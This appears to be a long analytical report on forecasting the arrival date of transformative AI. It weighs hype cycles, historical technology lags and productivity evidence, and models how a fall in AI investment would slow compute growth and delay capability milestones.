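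*Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, a far higher share than the Census Bureau finds, partly because the Bureau counts many very small businesses. More than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. This may be because the executives who used AI did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three years. That is very small compared with the laboratories' forecasts, even though most of the executives' firms were already paying for AI.

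## What the patterns say about the date of transformative AI

People draw three conclusions about dates from the hype cycle and Amara's law. Many sceptics think near dates come from hype and should be later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI could become very capable soon but will take decades to change the economy. Anyone who believes that people underestimate technology in the long run has a reason to distrust very late dates, such as AI researchers' forecast of 2098 for machines able to automate every occupation.

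A forecaster could accept all three, because they concern different quantities. Transformative AI means AI that has already had large effects, so its date is the year in which capable enough systems exist plus the years it takes for their use to change the economy. If the systems exist in 2030 and the economy needs 15 years to change, the date is 2045. Sceptics about hype mostly argue about when the systems will exist, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue about how long the economy will take to change.

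### Whether a boom makes an early date less likely

The case for moving near dates later is stronger when it explains why well-informed people would name dates that are too early than when it rests on the excitement alone. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from about 2023, argues that the full difficulty of some problems becomes clear only as people solve them. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its engineers can learn how it copes with windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to meet fire engines. Apparently nobody had foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. An estimate that counts only the difficulties known today will therefore be too short. The blogger suggests that this may explain why people overestimate a technology's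 effects in the short run, as Amara's law says they do. The blogger expected AGI to take decades.

Events since then have been mixed for this argument. In 2023 the blogger saw language models succeeding only at tasks that a person could do in a few minutes, without revision. By May 2026 even Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt most near dates, wrote of mounting evidence that AI agents can work almost unaided on certain tasks for very long periods. But METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, and messier ones could still involve difficulties that nobody has listed. The argument doesn't depend on a boom, so someone who accepts it should move the date later even if AI shares are cheap and there is little press coverage of AI.

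Bayes' rule shows what the boom itself adds. Call p the chance a forecaster gave to arrival by some year before considering the boom. Let b be the share of technologies arriving on time that had a boom, and c the share of all other technologies that had one. The chance after considering the boom is:

pb / (pb + (1 − p)c)

The likelihood ratio, b divided by c, is how much more common booms are among technologies that arrive on time than among those that don't. A boom raises the chance of on-time arrival if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Every figure in the first two rows of the table is an assumption.

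| Chance before | On-time technologies with a boom | Other technologies with a boom | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| 30% | 50% | 80% | 21% |
| 30% | 73% | 40% | 44% |
| 30% | 73% | 100% | 24% |

The 73% in the last two rows is the share of major innovations whose makers had a share-price bubble, according to the study by Sorescu and colleagues. It is the closest figure we have to a measured rate, but it is a poor stand-in for b because it covers all successful innovations, whether they succeeded late or not. Nobody has measured c, so the 40% is a guess and the 100% is its maximum possible value.

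The last row shows how little the boom supports the sceptic's case. Even if every technology that missed its date had a boom, a 30% chance of making the date would fall only to 24%. Cutting it to 10% would require booms to be about four times as common among technologies that miss the date as among those that make it, and research on bubbles doesn't suggest a gap that large. A reader who thinks, like most people, that booms are common among both groups should hardly move the date.

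In practice the update should be even smaller. Investors look at the same benchmark results and revenue figures as forecasters, so part of the boom reflects evidence the forecaster has already counted. The 30% may also already account for the boom if the forecaster assumed that heavy spending on computing would continue.

People also update too much on disappointment. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it underwhelming, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's work surged. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called this strange, since their argument had never depended on AI progress slowing down. They also asked how solid people's evidence could be if a single product launch changed their minds.

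### Stretching the forecast interval

A forecaster who wants to correct for optimism can skip the boom and multiply the forecast interval by a stretch factor. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* gives two candidates. If events move at 75% of the predicted pace, the remaining interval grows by a factor of 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. At 65% it grows by 1.54. Applied to claims that somebody might make at the end of 2026, these give:

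| Claimed interval | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (end of 2029) | 4 years (end of 2030) | 4.6 years (summer 2031) |
| 10 years (end of 2036) | 13.3 years (spring 2040) | 15.4 years (spring 2042) |

For a three-year forecast, the correction adds a year to a year and a half. Moving the date from 2029 to 2050 would take a factor of nearly eight. Early AI forecasts were off by factors that large. Machine translation took 10 to 12 times as long as Dostert expected, but he was extrapolating from a demonstration with a 250-word vocabulary.

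Stretching a forecast's timeline also lowers the chance of arrival by the original date. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival within ten years, with the same chance in each year, stretching the timeline by a factor of 1.33 lowers the ten-year chance to about 23%, and stretching it by 1.54 lowers it to about 21%.

There are several reasons not to apply these factors to other people's forecasts. *AI 2027* was an unusually fast scenario. Superforecasters asked in 2022 about AI's mathematics results expected too little, so their stretch factor was below 1, and applying 1.54 would make their forecasts worse. The grading also covered less than a year and mostly measured benchmarks, computing power and company finances. It left out effects on the wider economy, where Brooks's record with robots and cars suggests larger delays. The scenario also speeds up sharply later, as AI takes over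 AI research. Reality could run at 65% of the scenario's pace during the slower early part and then fall much further behind, or catch up if the acceleration came early. In the autumn of 2026 the AI Futures Project's own model turned out to have underestimated that acceleration.

Multiplying a forecast by a correction factor is right only when the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress. Someone who overlooked a step, such as two years of regulatory approval, should add two years, whether the forecast was three years or ten. Multiplying by 1.33 would add only about one year to the three-year forecast and more than three to the ten-year one.

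### Capable soon, transformative later

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have major effects. They expect AI's largest effects to unfold over decades.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages in their account. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. In a talk to a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matched each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for methods, experiments on how much a product helps its users for products, surveys for use, and economic statistics for adaptation. A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. GPT-4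 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam leaves out most of what lawyers do.

Progress at the early stages also needs feedback from the later ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in three hours because it could play against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn on real roads, which took more than a decade. Products that worked in testing can also fail in hospitals. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the cases when doctors used it. If most valuable work is more like driving and medicine than like chess, each improvement has to wait until people have used the previous version.

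Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on how intensively people use AI. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If an hour with AI produces 25% more, that raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. The best 2026 figures are similar. In a survey by Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues, executives who used AI did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or 3.75% of a 40-hour week, which implies a gain of about 0.9% on the same assumption. Programmers use AI far more than executives do, so a few occupations have already changed much more than the average suggests.

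Some of their other evidence has not held up. They noted in 2025 that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but then took about a year to reach 200 million, and they inferred that most of the people curious about it had already joined. By October 2025 OpenAI said it had 800 million weekly users. This doesn't undermine their broader point that trying a chatbot is easy and reorganising work around it is hard, because user counts don't show whether anyone has changed how they work.

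Radiology is their best test case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, the journalist Thompson reports that employment and wages in the profession are still rising. Narayanan adds that this doesn't seem to be due to any skill at which radiologists beat the software, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he is right, Hinton could have been right about capability and still wrong by decades about employment. But radiology is only one profession, and its licensing, legal liability and growing demand for scans make it a favourable example for a theory of delay.

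Narayanan and Kapoor do not attach a year to "decades". When forecasters ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because so much depends on what people choose to do. That is consistent with their view, but a forecaster who needs a number has to estimate one from the older cases they cite.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

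Electricity is the standard example of a long delay. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations, electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes and 8% of those in towns. He imagined an observer in 1900 finding electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a play on the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke about computers. Electrification of homes and factories passed 50% only around the 1920s, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and growth in manufacturing productivity accelerated after the First World War.

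The reason was that existing factories were built around steam power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to the shaft. Factories were tall and cramped so that every machine could be near the shaft. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light, single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a serviceable factory to get these gains, so they waited until it wore out.

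This explanation makes the delay partly predictable, since it depends on how long the old equipment lasts. A steel mill or a hospital building lasts for decades. An office that already runs on laptops and online software has much less equipment to replace, so 40 years is probably too long a lag for desk work. But the office still has to replace its routines, contracts and job descriptions, which can outlast a building, and no one has a good estimate of how long they last.

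Economists have a model of why the statistics look bad in the meantime. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) note that a firm adopting a new general-purpose technology must also invest in things that national accounts measure badly, such as training, new processes and reorganised data. In an invented example, a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop production work to redesign the firm around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, although those ten people are building something useful. In the third year all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured output per worker jumps by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started, and part of that gain makes up for the twenty person-years spent on redesign. Measured productivity falls below its true path and then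 rises above it, tracing a J on a graph.

For software, the effect was large and continuing in 2017. With the hidden investments included, American total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. AI's share was small but growing in this data, which predates ChatGPT. The 2021 published version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the same 15.9% for computer hardware and software together.

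The J-curve could explain why 80% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity, because firms in the dip would report that. But firms that had reorganised around a useless tool would report the same. The model also has no fixed timescale, so it can explain flat productivity in 2026 without giving any reason to expect a steep rise in 2030.

### Distrust of very late dates

Far fewer writers draw a conclusion about dates from the long-run half of Amara's law. Todd similarly claims that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, but his claim is about the short run. Greenstein's Digitopoly column gives the best reasoning for such a conclusion. He argues that, because of friction, early disappointment is a sign of delay rather than failure, but he doesn't infer a date from this.

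When a forecaster has made the years from capability to effect very long, Amara's reasoning supports shortening that second part of the sum, but not the first. A forecaster who says 2098 because they think machines lack abilities that nobody knows how to build is not making the mistake Amara described.

Very late dates have moved a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to automate every occupation by 2164. The date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the answers from December 2024, so it moved 66 years closer in little more than two years. This shows that the respondents had not thought hard about the number, or that chatbots had changed their minds, but it doesn't show that 2164 was wrong, which only the event could do.

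A better reason for caution about such dates does not depend on Amara's law. A 50% chance by 2098, spread evenly, is slightly under 1% a year from now on. The same researchers' date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply comes to about 4% a year. Anyone who accepts the later date has to believe, every year for seven decades, that a year of research on the present scale has only about a 1% chance of bringing about the change. That may be right for robots in every trade, but it is a strong opinion, and someone who gave the date only because they didn't know probably does not hold it.

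### If AI does the research and the deployment

In these accounts, effects are slow only because people take time to learn the tool, invent complementary products, redesign the work and persuade their colleagues. The most serious objection to applying any historical pattern to AI is that a capable enough AI could do these things itself.

The argument has two branches. In the first, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI does AI research and each improved system speeds up work on the next. This happens inside AI companies, so it doesn't depend on outside customers adopting anything. In the second, AI runs its own deployment. Earlier machines, such as electric motors, could not do this, and firms had to reorganise jobs around them. But as Second Thoughts notes, an AI that could read a firm's documents, learn its routines and ask sensible questions might fit itself to the job,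 as a new employee does. If an old firm refused to change, a start-up staffed mostly by AI could take its customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so a more capable AI would still be held up by them. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten or secret. New medical or economic knowledge requires experiments on people, and societies will not allow a thousandfold increase in those. In law, they add, faster work mostly intensifies the dispute, because both sides can file more documents.

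Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of that queue. If AI speeds up some share of a project and leaves the rest alone, the rest soon dominates:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster at it | Overall speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

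A drug that takes four years to discover and eight to test and license would take 8.4 years instead of 12 if AI made discovery ten times faster. Developing a piece of software, which needs few experiments and no regulator's approval, could take weeks instead of years. Even in AI research, companies have to wait for experiments that use scarce computing power, and thinking harder about an experiment doesn't make it run faster.

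The 2026 evidence from research is striking but narrow. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic, which in the terms of the table is what a company would get if AI did about 41% of the work instantly and did not help with the rest. This estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check. Companies' own demonstrations need discounting too. In May, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither it nor the code. They added that students write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents may have drawn on public examples.

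About a fifth of American firms were using AI by August, based on the Census Bureau's broader survey question, and most surveyed executives reported no effect on productivity or jobs. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Thompson quotes, says AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even translation.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict fast progress inside laboratories and slow change outside them. People who expect recursive self-improvement predict the same for this stage, since they expect laboratories to change first. The two sides disagree about what happens next. If those who expect self-improvement are right, the gap between a new capability and its widespread use should shrink as the systems improve, and the speed-up should spread from well specified tasks to messy ones. The rise in firms' use of AI since 2024 is consistent with both views.

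Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the body of their newsletter that their framework applies even to AI that improves itself. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. The footnote seems the better judgement. Their reply about bottlenecks is convincing for medicine, transport and government, where clinical trials, roads and parliaments would still slow change even if research became faster. It is much weaker for software, finance, media and AI research itself. Whether changes in those fields alone would amount to transformative AI depends on how literally one takes the comparison with the industrial revolution.

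Harm from misuse is an exception to the slow account. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, and they respond with proposals for making society more resilient, not with the claim that damage will take decades. Someone who counts a catastrophe from misuse as transformation should therefore put its date much closer to the date of the capability.

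### Choosing the comparison

Each of these arguments compares AI with a set of past cases, and the sets give incompatible answers.

The Segway scooter, virtual-reality headsets and home 3D printers are the usual examples of consumer gadgets that got excited early coverage and then found a modest number of buyers. If AI follows the same pattern, transformative AI will never arrive. This comparison was easier to defend in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reject it, and say that AI will not shrink into a niche as cryptocurrency did.

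General-purpose technologies, which many industries build on, have transformed economies at very different speeds. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850, about 80 years later. The lag for electricity was about 40 years from Edison's power stations. For information technology, it was about 24 years from the first microprocessor, in 1971, to the American productivity boom of the mid-1990s. Adding those lags to 2022, when ChatGPT was released, gives about 2103, 2062 and 2046. Each lag is roughly half the one before, and one more halving would give about 2035, though three cases chosen with hindsight cannot support that extrapolation. Choosing different starting events could also change each lag by decades, so a careful historian could use these cases to defend almost any date this century.

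A technology's effects on growth may also not last. Krugman accepts electrification as a good comparison but wants people to give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts technologies by their effect on growth. The light bulb raised productivity while it spread and then stopped adding anything. The dynamo continued to raise productivity because other industries kept finding uses for it, and the microscope did so because it helped scientists make discoveries. An AI that resembled the light bulb could spread everywhere by 2035 and still have a smaller effect than the industrial revolution.

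Of the historical comparisons, AI's own record gives the least support for expecting transformative AI soon. None of the booms of the 1960s, the 1980s and the years after 2012 produced human-level AI within ten years. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a few trials by adding one success and one failure to the record. With no successes in three attempts, it gives a chance of one in five. But the record is biased towards failure, because nobody would still be forecasting human-level AI if an earlier boom had produced it. The 20% estimate is therefore probably too low if today's systems are much better than those of earlier booms.

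Some critics think that all these sets are wrong. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks where they would move when machines replace brains. It argues that if Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to AGI within a few decades, "normal" is the wrong word, however gradually it comes. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, says more bluntly that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. An article in the IMF's magazine (IMF 2025) gives the opposite advice, that history should make people wary of extreme predictions, since railways and computers also inspired hopes and fears on this scale. Counting past cases can't settle the dispute, because no machine has ever done most human work.

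A forecaster who is unsure which set is right can weight them. The figures here are invented only to show which ones matter. Suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is zero if AI resembles a gadget, 10% if it resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, 20% if it resembles earlier AI booms, and 70% if it soon does most of its own research.

| Weight on gadgets | Weight on general-purpose technologies | Weight on earlier AI | Weight on self-improving AI | Chance by 2040 |
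|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 15% | 20.5% |
| 25% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 19% |
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 30% | 29.5% |

Moving 15 points of weight from general-purpose technologies to gadgets, which is roughly what a sceptic about hype would ask for, lowers the chance by 1.5 points. Moving the same weight to self-improving AI raises it by nine points. The forecast therefore depends most on the weight given to self-improving AI, for which there are no historical cases. METR's measurements of research inside a single company are better evidence about that possibility than any curve of expectations.

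## How a fall in AI investment would move the date

An AI investment boom is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, so it should hardly change a forecaster's date. But a crash could delay AI development. Investors fund AI companies because they expect large advances, the companies spend the money on computing power, and more computing power has so far produced more capable models. A fall in share prices changes the date of transformative AI only if it reduces the computing power that developers can use.

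### From expectations to money

Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, do most of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they invested over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the money went on chips and data centres. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, also gives each company's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment.

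| Company | Investment, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned investment, all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over in the same quarter. They now have to raise outside money to keep building. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the big cloud companies to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by financially sound companies. Much of the borrowing doesn't appear on balance sheets. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*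 reports the European Central Bank's estimate that the companies had over $4 trillion of such commitments by the end of June.

Suppliers also finance their own customers. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. A chip maker that helps a customer pay for chips records a sale whether or not anyone wants what the customer does with them.

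So far, the big companies have not cut their investment plans in response to the fall in share prices. The Nasdaq peaked on 6 October, and by 25 November an index of American chip companies was over 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). But at the end of November the brokerage JM Financial projected that the four companies would invest $935 billion in 2027, up 28%, according to NDTV Profit. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the big cloud companies. Most of the companies will give their own figures for 2027 in late January.

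Smaller firms depend more on investors' mood. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had bonds yielding almost 18% in late November, a rate at which it could hardly borrow to expand. In September OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Its rival Anthropic had just raised over $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The date of the first very capable system depends on the best-funded developer, so a slump that ruined several AI companies but spared one would delay that date less than the total fall in investment suggests.

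### From money to computing power

Computing power for training has grown much faster than spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computing used to train the leading models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, which is a rough assumption, an 84% rise in spending buys about 2.6 times as much computing as the year before. Developers made up the difference partly by using more of their machines for a single model and training it for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely.

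The same assumption applied to JM Financial's projection for 2027 gives 1.8 times as much new computing as in 2026. The growth of new computing would therefore slow a good deal even if the boom continued. (These are purchases by companies that also rent computers to banks and shops, so an individual AI developer's computing power could grow much faster or slower.)

Supply delays, building permits and power connections also limit how fast companies can add computing power. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In the November midterm elections, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres. A company waiting for a building permit or a power line could not have spent all its money on time, so losing some of its funding would reduce its computing power by less than the sum suggests. A large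 fall in investment would still mean less computing power, but the effect would take a while to show, since companies tend to finish what they have started. British railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did.

### From computing power to capability

Few forecasters have calculated what less computing power would do to their dates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect on the time horizon that METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on "effective compute":

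Y = F(A × C)

Here C is the computing power used for training, and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much the developers' methods get out of each unit of it. Developers improve their methods by running experiments, which also need computing power, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If developers divide their computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions, halving the growth rate of that computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because better methods arrive more slowly too.

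To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then applied their forecasting model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI able to do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

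This scenario is a planned slowdown rather than a crash, and progress has already been faster than its dates assume. Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. METR's figures from January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and other estimates since then are nearer four months. In the spring, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. In that case the slowdown would delay only milestones harder than one-month tasks.

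The recent acceleration also weakens the argument behind the model, which assumes that the time horizon and computing power both grow at constant rates. But the point about experiments doesn't depend on the exact trend, and it is very important for estimating the effect of a slump.

### A slump applied to a four-year forecast

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a milestone four years away needs about 50,600 times today's effective compute. If a slump cuts the growth of training compute to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress then runs at ln 4.5 / ln 15, or 56%, of the old rate.

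If the slump lasts two years, developers make 1.1 years' worth of progress during it and have 2.9 years' worth left, so the milestone arrives after 4.9 years. If the slump is permanent, the milestone arrives after 7.2 years.

The calculation assumes that capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute and that algorithmic progress continues at 3× a year throughout the slump. The right-hand column of the table drops the second assumption and instead slows algorithmic progress in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues do.

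| What happens to the growth of training compute | Arrival if algorithmic progress is unharmed | Arrival if it slows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| No slump | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times a year for two years, then 5 times again | 4.9 years | 5.5 years |
| No growth for two years, then 5 times again | 5.2 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 times a year for two years, then 3 times | 5.6 years | 7.1 years |
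| 1.5 times a year permanently | 7.2 years | 15.9 years |

A temporary slump delays the milestone by at most the length of the slump, provided that computing power doesn't shrink and its growth then returns to the old rate. The large delays come from slumps after which growth never fully recovers.

Assuming that the slump doesn't slow algorithmic progress probably makes the estimated delay too short. A developer short of money could protect its biggest training run for a while by taking computing power from experiments. If training uses a tenth of its research computing, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation, it could make the run five times bigger without buying more computing power, but only once. That would leave less for experiments and slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which progress depends on the number of staff, which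 grows 1.6 times a year at OpenAI. A company in trouble would probably stop hiring, but if hiring continued at that rate through the slump, progress would run at about 34% of the old rate, and the milestone would arrive after 5.3 years in the two-year slump and 11.6 years in the permanent one.

The logarithmic assumption could make the estimated delay too short or too long. The levelling off among the largest Llama and Qwen models suggests that each further multiplication of compute yields slightly smaller gains. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for this, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. But their model assumes that AI cannot speed up AI research without much more computing power. If METR is right that AI already accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, progress could slow less in a slump than the table suggests. Research would still need computing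 power for experiments, so a slump would probably have some effect.

The starting figures are uncertain too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 37. Across that range, the permanent slump puts the milestone between 5.2 and 8.5 years away, if the slump doesn't slow algorithmic progress. Compute growth of 5 times a year is also a high baseline when spending growth is already slowing. For a forecaster who had expected 3 times a year, the two-year slump would move the milestone only from 4 years away to 4.6, and the permanent slump would move it to 5.8.

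### Whether there will be a slump

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August 2025 that he thought investors were overexcited about AI. In October Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the boom an industrial bubble and said society would keep the inventions after investors had lost their money. In November Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said there were "elements of irrationality" in the boom, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he saw something very different from a bubble. Alphabet has since raised its planned investment for 2026 from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion. Executives can evidently believe that investors are overexcited and still keep spending, because a company that stops first risks losing the market to the others.

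The ECB says that AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and Realtid reports that it compares the rapid move to debt with both the dot-com and the American housing bubbles, without calling AI a bubble. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes an IMF scenario in which disappointment over productivity or profits leads to a sharp fall in AI investment, which lowers world output by 1.1% and American output by 1.8% by 2028. An IMF official thought that even this would probably not cause a global recession.

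The economics commentator Noah Smith told The Economist in 2024 that AI would go through an expensive build-out, a huge bust when people realised they did not know how to use it productively, and a slow revival as they worked it out. He was describing adoption, and *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, the article that reports his view, casts doubt on his forecast. It estimates that only about a fifth of technologies go through such a cycle and recover. If he is right, and developers still need much more computing power to reach a milestone, the bust will also cut the revenue and investment that would pay for that computing power. The fourth row of the table, with a two-year slump and a weaker recovery, is closest to his sequence and adds 1.6 to 3.1 years.

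Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that what is bad for AI's investors need not be bad for AI, and that a sell-off could bring some discipline. The argument largely held for railways, which already worked before the boom. It is less convincing for AI, because the next version costs far more to develop than the last.

Those who think the spending is justified point to sales. Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI. Google consumă 9 miliarde de dolari* (2026) reports that Google's quarterly cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose by 48%. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion. JM Financial describes the fall in share prices as a "repricing" of money, political permission and the quality of financing, and says that company earnings remain strong.

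Amazon and Google together plan to invest about $420 billion in 2026. If 60% of this goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and power supplies that last twenty, and investors want an 8% return, the investment costs roughly $92 billion in its first year. The two companies' cloud revenue, converted to an annual rate, rose by about $113 billion over the past year. That covers the cost only if electricity, staff and other running costs take less than about a fifth of the new revenue, which is unlikely. But much of the equipment was not yet producing revenue when the companies reported, and Amazon's planned investment includes warehouses. The spending therefore makes sense if revenue keeps growing quickly for another year or two, and nobody can yet show that it will. Some of the growth also comes from AI developers spending investors' money.

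A forecaster can allow for a slump without deciding whether AI is a bubble. Suppose they give a 30% chance to the two-year slump and a 10% chance to the permanent one. If algorithmic progress is unharmed, those slumps delay a four-year forecast by 0.9 and 3.2 years respectively, and the expected delay is about seven months. If algorithmic progress slows with compute, the expected delay is about 20 months, most of it from the 10% chance of a permanent slump. For anyone who thinks a crash is likely, estimating how long it would last is therefore more useful than estimating when it would start.

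### What a bust would leave behind

How quickly development could resume after a fall in investment depends on what survives. Railway track and optical fibre can stay in use for decades, but AI chips become outdated much faster. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a new chip offers about 5.4 times as much computing per dollar as one bought five years earlier, and about 29 times as much as one bought ten years earlier. Older chips also take up scarce electricity that newer ones would use more efficiently.

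Realtid reports the ECB's warning that the companies' debts run for longer than the useful lives of many of the chips they financed. This is a serious problem for lenders, because the chips may be worth little by the time a company goes bankrupt. Creditors of a railway company that went bankrupt in 1850 were left with a railway.

The ageing of existing chips during a slump is a smaller problem for the date, because the chips are young. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four big companies made about a quarter of all their investment to date in the first nine months of 2026. Most of those chips would still be working after a two-year slump. Bankrupt owners would probably sell them cheaply, and a surviving developer could train its models for less. After a ten-year slump the chips would be nearly worthless, but somebody could replace their computing power for about 3% of the original price if prices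 kept falling at the assumed rate. Prices would fall more slowly if the slump also cut the chip makers' research, which AI customers now largely pay for.

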